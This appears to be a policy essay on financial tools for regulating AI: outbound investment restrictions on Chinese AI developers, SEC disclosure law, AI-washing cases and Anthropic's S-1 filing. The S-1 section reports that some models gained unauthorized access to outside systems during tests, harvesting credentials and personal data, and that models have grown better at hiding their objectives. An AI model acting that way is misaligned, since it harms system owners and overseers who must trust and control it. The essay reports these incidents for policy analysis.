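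Congress would also have to choose between imposing limits immediately and giving the president a standby power. One supporter of the 1969 act compared it to a "spare tire" that nobody would want to be without. Senator Jesse Helms, who wanted to repeal it, argued that having it put presidents under pressure to use it whenever they needed to look active. Carter's decision to invoke the act in 1980 supports Helms's argument. A standby power over AI credit could create the same temptation after any alarming incident, whether or not tighter credit would help. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring a published finding on how the limits would make AI safer, and by having the limits expire after a few months unless it voted to extend them.

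## Outbound investment restrictions as an authorized financial tool

Congress has already passed a law that restricts investment in companies because of the AI they develop, though only companies tied to China and a few other rivals. Outbound investment restrictions bar a country's investors from funding certain activities abroad, or require them to report those investments. President Johnson's limits on foreign lending in the 1960s aimed to keep dollars at home regardless of how borrowers used them, whereas the current program restricts American investment based on what a company is building.

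### From emergency order to statute

On August 9, 2023, President Biden declared a national emergency over countries that exploit American investment to develop military, intelligence and surveillance technology. Executive Order 14105 named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and covered semiconductors, quantum computing and AI. Biden relied on the 1977 emergency powers law that Trump later used for the tariffs in *Learning Resources*. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) explains that this law expressly lets a president stop Americans from acquiring property in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest. The order therefore had a stronger legal basis than the tariffs.

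The Treasury wrote the detailed rule and has run the Outbound Investment Security Program since January 2, 2025. The program is based on an emergency, so it lasts only as long as the president wants it to. Trump renewed the emergency in August 2025 rather than letting it lapse.

Congress gave the program its own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), on December 18, 2025. The act was part of that year's defense authorization bill and lasts seven years. Members had debated the idea since 2016. They weakened or dropped similar provisions in a 2018 law, partly under pressure from business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). Later proposals included government review of each deal and sanctions on named companies. The version that passed kept the Treasury's approach of banning some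 investments and requiring notice of others. According to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025), the act added supercomputing and hypersonic systems and extended the program to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and, while Nicolás Maduro's government remained in power, Venezuela.

The act's text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), gives the Treasury secretary considerable discretion but also holds the secretary accountable. The secretary "may prohibit" investments in certain technologies and sets the technical limits. The secretary must report to Congress every year on enforcement and notify the relevant committees within five business days of exempting a deal in the national interest. In a penalty case, the Treasury must prove the violation. The act also authorizes $150 million a year for two years. By comparison, the committee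 that reviews foreign investment in the United States had about $45 million in 2025, according to Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025).

The Treasury proposed new rules under the act on October 22, 2026. It is taking comments until December 7 and must issue a final version by March 13, 2027. Until the new rules take effect, investors have to follow the January 2025 rules.

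### Who must comply, and what the rules cover

The rules apply to US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, to companies organized under US law, and to anyone in the United States. American investors must also stop the foreign companies they control from making banned investments. An American who works for a foreign fund may not direct a deal that would be illegal for an American fund.

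A covered investment can be a purchase of shares, a joint venture, a new factory or research center, or a stake in a foreign fund that is likely to invest in China. A loan counts only if it gives the lender something like an owner's rights, such as a seat on the board or a share of the profits. An American bank can therefore make an ordinary loan to a Chinese AI developer without breaking these rules. The Treasury chose this scope because it was worried about the advice, contacts and reputation that a venture capital firm brings along with its money, which can attract other investors.

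The rules exempt shares that trade on a stock exchange. If a Chinese developer lists in Hong Kong, as MiniMax did in January 2026, American funds can buy its shares there. The rules also exempt limited partners, who supply money to a fund but don't manage it, if they invest $2 million or less.

The Treasury does not approve deals in advance, so investors have to find out what a company does and decide whether the rules allow the purchase. Not knowing a fact does not protect them from liability if a reasonable inquiry would have revealed it.

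For AI, the current rules depend on a system's purpose and the amount of computing power used to train it, measured in operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10²³ operations in about seven hours and 10²⁵ in about a month.

| What the Chinese company develops | Rules since January 2025 | October 2026 proposal |
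|---|---|---|
| A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Ban | Ban |
| A model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequences such as DNA | Ban | Ban |
| AI that it intends for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Ban | Ban |
| Any other model trained with more than 10²³ operations | Notice | Ban |
| Smaller systems for cybersecurity or for controlling robots | Notice | Ban |
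| Other AI systems | No restriction | Ban |

The limit is lower for biology because of the fear that a fairly small specialized model could help design a pathogen. According to the National Law Review, a company that only adapts another firm's model for its own internal, non-commercial use does not count as a developer.

WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban investment in companies that develop any "super intelligence system". The phrase here is Trump's preferred term for AI, not the AI safety term for a system far more capable than any human. The definition would cover almost anything that runs on a model, including self-driving cars and drones. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which has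 made it impossible to identify advanced models with any single benchmark. The new rules would exclude investments of $50,000 or less and continue to exempt stock purchases, according to Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).

An investor who challenged the blanket ban by citing the act's call for the "least burdensome alternative" that achieves the Treasury's objectives would probably lose. The act says only that the secretary "should" weigh this "to the extent practicable", and it expressly leaves the technical limits to the Treasury.

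### A fund buys into a Chinese developer

A California venture fund wants to pay $20 million for 5% of a private company in Shanghai that trains language models. Its lawyers ask how much computing power the company's largest model required. For the usual kind of language model, a good approximation is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the numbers that the model learns and tokens are the pieces of text, roughly short words, that it learns from. The company's largest model has 70 billion parameters, and it trained on 10 trillion tokens. That makes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³, or 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The total is above 10²³ and below 10²⁵, so the fund may buy the shares under the current rules if it notifies the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal.

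A year later the company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The fund can keep the shares it already owns, but it can't buy more. If it bought more anyway, the Treasury could force it to sell the new shares. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater, so for another $20 million purchase it would be $40 million. The fixed sum was $377,700 in 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Inflates Fines for Shady Tech Investments in Risky Nations* (2025).

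Under the October proposal, the fund could not have made even the first investment. In either case, though, the developer might get the same $20 million from an investor in Shanghai or Abu Dhabi. It would lose the fund's advice and contacts, and perhaps some time, but could still train the model.

### Enforcement and effects

The Treasury has announced one penalty. In April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, bought a stake of about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. The fund was free to make the investment, but Amidi was required to notify the Treasury and didn't. The Treasury fined it $200,000, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). The fine was more than twice the value of the investment, which the fixed maximum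 allowed.

A harder case involved Manus, an AI agent start-up with Chinese founders. In April 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in it, Foreign Investment Watch reported. The Treasury looked into the deal but struggled to justify its review because Manus had moved its legal home to Singapore. The October proposal would close this gap by covering any company whose main business is in China or whose management takes direction from a Chinese person.

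The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications of investments in semiconductors and AI in the program's first 21 months. These show that some American money still goes to Chinese technology companies. They don't show how much investment the rules have stopped, because investors don't have to report deals they abandon.

American investors used to matter a great deal to Chinese AI. Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University found in 2023 that Americans took part in 401 investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. Those deals, which included money from other investors, totaled $40.2 billion, or 37% of all the money Chinese AI companies raised in that period.

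Most of the retreat seems to have come before the program. Venture capital deals in China with American investors fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to the data firm PitchBook, and Biden signed his order in August 2023. China's crackdown on its own technology companies and its slowing economy had already put investors off. Some may also have expected restrictions. The American venture firm Sequoia announced in June 2023 that it would split off its Chinese business, which was under scrutiny from a House committee. The program's effect is hard to separate from these other factors, and it may have done more to keep American investors from returning than to drive them out.

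It is unclear whether the lost investment slowed Chinese AI. DeepSeek, whose models surprised American investors in January 2025, had relied on money from its founder's Chinese hedge fund, and a ban on American investment could do little to slow a company funded that way.

### Europe's request for information

On January 15, 2025, the European Commission recommended that EU countries review their investors' deals abroad in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. It asked them to look at deals as far back as 2021, including acquisitions, joint ventures and venture capital, and to report in full by June 30, 2026. The recommendation isn't binding and doesn't ban any deals. Before anyone decided on restrictions, the Commission wanted to find out whether European investment was helping potential enemies get important technology.

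The COINS Act directs the American government to encourage its allies to adopt similar restrictions. Without them, a chip or biotechnology company that can't get money from American investors may get it from British or French ones. Rhodium expects the United States to use trade agreements to press its partners for similar rules.

### What the program says about mandates

Most of the objection that regulators are exceeding their mandates does not apply to the investments this program covers. Congress stated the program's purpose and named AI as one of the technologies. The Treasury secretary, whom the president can dismiss, makes the decisions, and no central bank or bank supervisor has to interpret its powers more broadly.

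A financial rule can distinguish between AI developers by what they build, as the current outbound investment rules do by tying a ban on investment to the size of a training run. This is easier with venture capital than with most kinds of finance, because a fund negotiating for a stake can refuse to invest until it sees the developer's training records, while someone buying a data center bond usually has no such opportunity.

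However, the computing thresholds may not stay effective for much more than two years. If the computation needed for training falls as fast as in the earlier example, a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train in January 2025 would take 5 × 10²⁴ in January 2027, below the threshold for a ban. The Treasury can solve this problem by banning investment in all Chinese AI, because it isn't trying to preserve a Chinese AI industry. A government that wanted its own AI industry to continue at a slower pace could not do the same.

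The program is also poor evidence that Congress wants to slow AI in general. The act's stated aim is to stop American money from helping foreign adversaries with "military modernization efforts, surveillance states, and human rights abuses". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, announcing Amidi's fine, said the program would "preserve America's technological leadership". A fund that may not invest in a developer in Shanghai can still finance one in California, whatever the size of the model it trains. Some of the money that the program keeps out of China may go to American developers instead.

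The Treasury could not use the act against those developers. The secretary can add new technologies, and has proposed adding biotechnology, but the company receiving the investment must still have ties to one of the listed countries.

### The same design at home

Congress could pass a similar law for American developers, but a close copy would not work well. The exemption for listed shares would let investors keep buying shares in the hyperscalers, which could also spend their own profits on AI without triggering the law. Ordinary loans and bonds would be exempt too. The ban would fall mainly on private start-ups that sell shares to venture funds, and many of those would turn to foreign investors because the law would restrict only American ones.

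Congress could remove the exemptions and bar developers from accepting the money, whatever its source. But if Congress is regulating developers, it could also limit their training runs directly. The United States restricts investment in Chinese AI partly because it has no authority over laboratories in China. It does have authority over American laboratories, so the main reason for regulating through investors doesn't apply to them.

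A domestic financial rule might still be useful for its timing, because developers often raise money before they buy the chips for a new model. Congress could, for example, require any developer raising more than $1 billion to pass an independent security and safety review first. Investors would then have a reason to ask about safety early, and the government could object before the developer had spent the money. The rule would not affect a developer that could pay for its next model from revenue. Someone would also have to decide what counts as passing the review, and the Treasury has no particular expertise in that.

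A clear statute would settle whether the government had the power to use financial regulation to slow AI. Developers could still bring free-speech claims, and judges might defer to the government less than they do on measures against foreign threats.

A law restricting investment in American companies would face larger political obstacles, because those companies' employees and investors vote in congressional elections. Congress took about nine years to get from its first proposals to the COINS Act, even though the companies that lost funding under it were foreign.

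## Investor disclosure and AI-washing cases

The SEC would not need a new law to punish an AI developer that lied to investors about safety. Protecting investors is the agency's job, and it can do that without deciding whether AI is good or bad for the world. Disclosure is therefore the financial tool least open to the objection that a regulator is exceeding its mandate. But it does not stop a company from creating a danger, as long as the company tells investors the truth about it.

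### What counts as material

Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe their business, finances and main risks, and they may not mislead investors about anything material. The Supreme Court defined "material" in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about disclosure to shareholders voting on a sale of the business. A fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important". The Court rejected a looser test that covered any fact a shareholder *might* consider important, because companies afraid of lawsuits would then bury investors in trivia.

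*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) concerned a manufacturer, Basic, that had denied three times that it was negotiating a merger when it was. The Supreme Court held that the materiality of a possible event depends on how likely it is and how much it would affect the company. The test is a form of single materiality because it considers only effects on the company.

A company has to answer the questions on the SEC's forms and can't tell half-truths, but it doesn't have to announce every material fact immediately.

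Suppose a developer's model breaks into another company's computers during a test. Investors would want to know if customers were likely to leave or a regulator might halt sales, but they might not care about a break-in that cost a few thousand dollars to clean up. The SEC requires companies to report material cybersecurity incidents within four business days of deciding they are material. That rule concerns a company's own systems and data, so it may not cover what a model does to another company's systems.

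The developer would be at greater legal risk if it later warned investors that a model "could" gain unauthorized access when one already had. In 2018 Google found a bug that had exposed users' private data, and its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let a shareholder lawsuit over this go ahead, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

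A missed safety commitment is material if investors relied on it when judging something that affects the company's value. Judges usually dismiss vague promises, such as "we take safety seriously", as sales talk, and a developer that openly drops a commitment has not misled anyone. But a developer that told investors it had tested a model for dangerous abilities when it hadn't would be making a false statement of fact. The closest precedent is the case against Boeing, which told the public after a 2018 crash that its 737 MAX was as safe as any airplane that had ever flown. An internal review had already found a safety problem in the plane's flight control software. Boeing settled with the SEC for $200 million in 2022 without admitting wrongdoing.

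A dangerous capability is the hardest of the three to fit into the test. In a hypothetical example, a developer worth $1 trillion finds that its model could help an amateur make a virus, and it estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an attack that would destroy the company. The expected yearly loss to shareholders is $10 million, or 0.001% of the company's value. If there is also a 1% chance that the government will ban the model, which would cost the company $100 billion, the expected loss from the ban is $1 billion, so an investor could reasonably care much more about the ban than about the virus.

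### The AI-washing cases

The SEC's AI cases have mostly concerned AI-washing, meaning false or exaggerated claims to investors about a firm's use of AI or what its AI can do. The first two, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, led to combined penalties of $400,000 (EconoTimes, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*, 2026). *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes a more recent suit accusing two shell companies of impersonating advisers from well-known financial firms in WhatsApp groups and taking money from more than 300 people.

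| Defendant | False or allegedly false claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia (2024) | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions (2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and offered expert AI-driven forecasts | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company (2025) | Its AI took drive-through orders without human help | Order to stop, no penalty |
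| Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate (2025) | AI completed customers' purchases | SEC suit and criminal charges |
| Two shell companies running a crypto platform (2026) | AI produced trading signals, which did not exist | SEC suit over $12.5 million |

Presto also failed to tell investors that another company owned and ran the AI in its first version. When Presto introduced its own AI, people still had to step in on the vast majority of orders. The SEC waived a penalty partly because Presto was in poor financial shape. Saniger raised more than $42 million for Nate, and the SEC alleges that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed the purchases by hand.

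In each of these cases, the SEC accused someone of overstating the use of AI. None concerned safety, and a developer hiding a danger would be understating what its AI could do. AI-washing cases may even help the leading developers slightly, since investors who avoid fake AI companies have more money to invest in real ones.

The SEC has begun to look at AI developers too. In October 2026, its enforcement director, David Woodcock, said it was examining AI companies' disclosures (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). Investors were worried at the time about circular deals and a possible bubble. Woodcock named no companies and said the agency did not want to stand in the way of innovation. According to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, the agency's lawyers are looking for two kinds of fraud: scams that use AI to fool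 people on social media, and companies' failure to disclose their use of AI properly.

The SEC is also bringing fewer cases. It brought 348 enforcement actions and obtained about $1.1 billion in the year to September 2026, both lower than the year before, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Its leaders say they don't measure success by such totals and want staff to open more cases that fit their priorities. Shareholders can sue without the SEC. The consultancy Cornerstone Research counted 15 new AI-related securities class actions in 2024, up from 7 in 2023.

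### Proposals for AI disclosure rules

No SEC rule deals specifically with AI. In June 2024 the agency's staff said that existing requirements could cover it, and that companies needed a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects.

In December 2025 the Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the SEC, called for more disclosure. It recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, if they do, and report any material effects on their operations and customers. Its reason, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was a "lack of consistency" that makes companies hard to compare. The SEC's *Meeting Minutes* record 14 votes in favor, two against and two abstentions.

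SEC chairman Paul Atkins rejected the idea at the same meeting. He said investors "can rely on our current principles-based rules" to learn how AI affects companies, according to Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance*. Commissioner Hester Peirce was also skeptical, but Caroline Crenshaw, then the commission's only Democrat, called the recommendation "very helpful" in the SEC's *Remarks at the Meeting of the Investor Advisory Committee* (2025).

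In a March 2026 speech, Atkins applied the reasonable-shareholder test to AI, according to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026). He argued that if every new technology becomes a "pretext for new line items", the useful facts get lost among the rest, as quoted in Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*. The Supreme Court had the same worry in 1976. A commentary on freewritings.law argues that under the board proposal, hardly any company would admit that it has no need for oversight, so nearly all would write the same generic paragraph.

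The dispute has limited bearing on safety because the committee was thinking of ordinary companies that use AI, and a retailer and a frontier laboratory would have answered the same questions. Under a rule designed for safety, developers would instead report facts such as serious incidents, the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and changes to their safety policies.

President Trump wrote on November 28, 2026 that Atkins would soon make the term "Super Intelligence" mandatory in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Inquisitr's *Trump says SEC's Paul Atkins will make 'Super Intelligence' mandatory* (2026) notes that it was unclear how the SEC could require this. The agency could perhaps require the term in companies' filings, but it would struggle to show that the change protected investors. A company that had to call its customer-service chatbot "super intelligence" would be exaggerating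 its technology to investors, much like the companies penalized in AI-washing cases.

### Three disclosure rules with wider goals

Supporters of other causes have tried to use disclosure to change how companies behave. Their record shows how far the SEC's authority extends when a rule has a second purpose.

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered the SEC to make companies report whether their products contained tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbors. The purpose was humanitarian, because armed groups there were using the minerals to fund a war. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, later complained that such mandates seemed aimed more at putting social pressure on companies than at informing investors. But the SEC was not expanding its own mandate, because Congress had given it the task.

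Manufacturers challenged the rule. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld most of it but struck down, as compelled speech, a requirement that some companies state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The court confirmed this in 2015. The judges thought the statement forced a company to confess to having blood on its hands, even if it had only failed to trace a supplier. Courts would therefore be less likely to strike down a law requiring AI developers to report safety incidents than one requiring them to state that a model "has not been found to be safe".

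The conflict minerals rule also did little for the people it was meant to help. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2024 that peace and security in the area had not improved. Many companies could not find out where their minerals came from.

Congress had given no such order for the climate disclosure rule of March 2024. The SEC justified the rule as information for investors and weakened it in response to criticism. The final version required large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions only if these were material, and dropped a proposal to cover suppliers' and customers' emissions. Republican-led states and business groups still sued, arguing that the SEC was making environmental policy. Peirce had objected two years earlier that "we are not the Securities and Environment Commission". The agency suspended the rule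 within a month, so no company ever had to comply, and in March 2025, after Trump took office, it voted to stop defending the rule.

In 2021 the SEC approved a Nasdaq rule that asked listed companies to publish figures on their directors' sex, race and sexual orientation, and to have at least two directors from underrepresented groups or explain why not. The full federal appeals court in New Orleans struck the rule down in December 2024 by 9 votes to 8. The SEC had argued that disclosure is itself one of the law's purposes. The majority replied that disclosure has to serve one of the aims Congress set, such as preventing fraud, and that the link between fraud and directors' backgrounds was too weak.

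That ruling shows that courts can strike down a rule even if it only requires disclosure. Its reach is limited, though, because the court was interpreting the part of the law on stock exchanges' rules, and other sections let the SEC itself require whatever it finds "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". Since *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves how much that phrase covers. A disclosure rule on AI incidents would be easier to defend than Nasdaq's, because an incident can plainly cost shareholders money, but it would be harder to defend if the SEC justified it as a way to slow AI.

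### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's 2026 share sale shows how much existing law can make a company disclose. The company submitted a confidential draft on June 1 and on October 26 published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. The filing's list of risks runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

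Much of the list is ordinary. Anthropic has promised to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing, some of it regardless of customer demand, and failing to meet one obligation could cause defaults on others. But the company also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One found a password, used it to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing their own goals or trying to escape oversight.

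*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes other warnings from Anthropic, including that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) could undermine that work. The models have also become better at hiding their objectives, and the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

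Mills called Anthropic's S-1 unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it understates the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as routine. Both descriptions are fair. Few companies have told investors anything so alarming, but Anthropic gives little indication of how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. The materiality standard does not clearly require companies to disclose a probability, and they have little reason to volunteer one.

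Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on managing the dangers of its models, includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a November 2 amendment to its filings that it might soon reach this threshold. The company also said it had no plans to let its Claude models design and build their successors without meaningful human oversight, and was considering changing the policy to preserve human control. In a further amendment on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than current ones.

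It is hard to know how much of this Anthropic disclosed because of securities law. The policy already commits the company to publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them, so it might have announced the threshold anyway. But securities law lets people who buy shares in a public offering sue the company over a false statement in the S-1 without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. A voluntary safety report carries no comparable liability unless the company misleads investors with it.

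OpenAI has told the public much less through this channel. It announced on June 8 that it had filed a confidential draft, but it had not decided when to sell shares and said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The technology writer Michael Parekh reported that by late October observers expected the sale in 2027. OpenAI must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, but it never has to publish it if it drops the plan. Meanwhile, it can raise money privately. The rules against fraud still apply, as they did in Saniger's case, but the investors can agree to keep what they learn secret.

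### Whether disclosure slows anything

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite its warnings. The company sold about $81 billion of shares on November 19, the largest initial offering on record, and the Associated Press reported that the price rose 17% on the first day. Investors might have paid more without the warnings. If the warnings had lowered the price by 5%, Anthropic would have received about $4 billion less, a small amount compared with the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it already had and its roughly $800 billion of computing commitments. Some disclosures may have raised the price. As 杨 noted, a company that warns investors its AI is about to accelerate its own research also advertises its technical lead.

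Lawsuits could cost more. Suppose Anthropic had left a serious incident out of its S-1, and the shares fell 20% below the offering price when investors learned of it. Buyers could claim up to about $16 billion. That is a strong reason to keep good records of incidents and report them accurately, but a weaker reason to prevent them, because a company that discloses a danger is largely protected from later investor claims about it. The money would also go to shareholders, not to anyone the model had hurt.

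Climate research offers better evidence that disclosure changes behavior. Britain made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions from 2013. Benedikt Downar and colleagues found in 2021 that these companies then cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar European companies, with no significant change in profit margins. Sorabh Tomar studied an American program that publishes emissions for each large industrial site and found that emissions fell by 7.9%. He concluded that companies had compared themselves with their competitors and seen where they could do better.

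These companies mostly became cleaner without producing less. If AI disclosure worked the same way, developers might take more care but would not necessarily slow down. That would be encouraging for people who mainly want safer AI, but not for those who want governments to have more time to act.

Companies also find ways to avoid the pressure. Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Liang found that when power companies owned both plants covered by the American program and plants too small to report, they shifted emissions to the plants that did not report. A developer could do something similar by keeping its riskiest models for internal use and telling investors only about the ones it sells.

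Economists disagree about whether disclosure makes capital more expensive for polluters. Patrick Bolton and Marcin Kacperczyk found in 2021 that American companies with higher emissions had higher share returns, which suggests investors wanted to be paid for the risk. Jitendra Aswani and colleagues replied that the result came largely from estimated emissions and disappeared when they used the figures companies reported themselves. Even if investors do charge polluters more, pollution could increase. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found that the dirtiest companies tended to pollute more when financing became more expensive, since cleaner methods usually need money up front.

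Tomar's explanation also depends on companies being able to compare their emissions, and AI incidents are much harder to compare. An investor can read that four of Anthropic's models broke into outside systems, but can't tell whether that is a worse record than a competitor's without knowing how many tests each company ran, how hard the tests were and what each company counted as a break-in.
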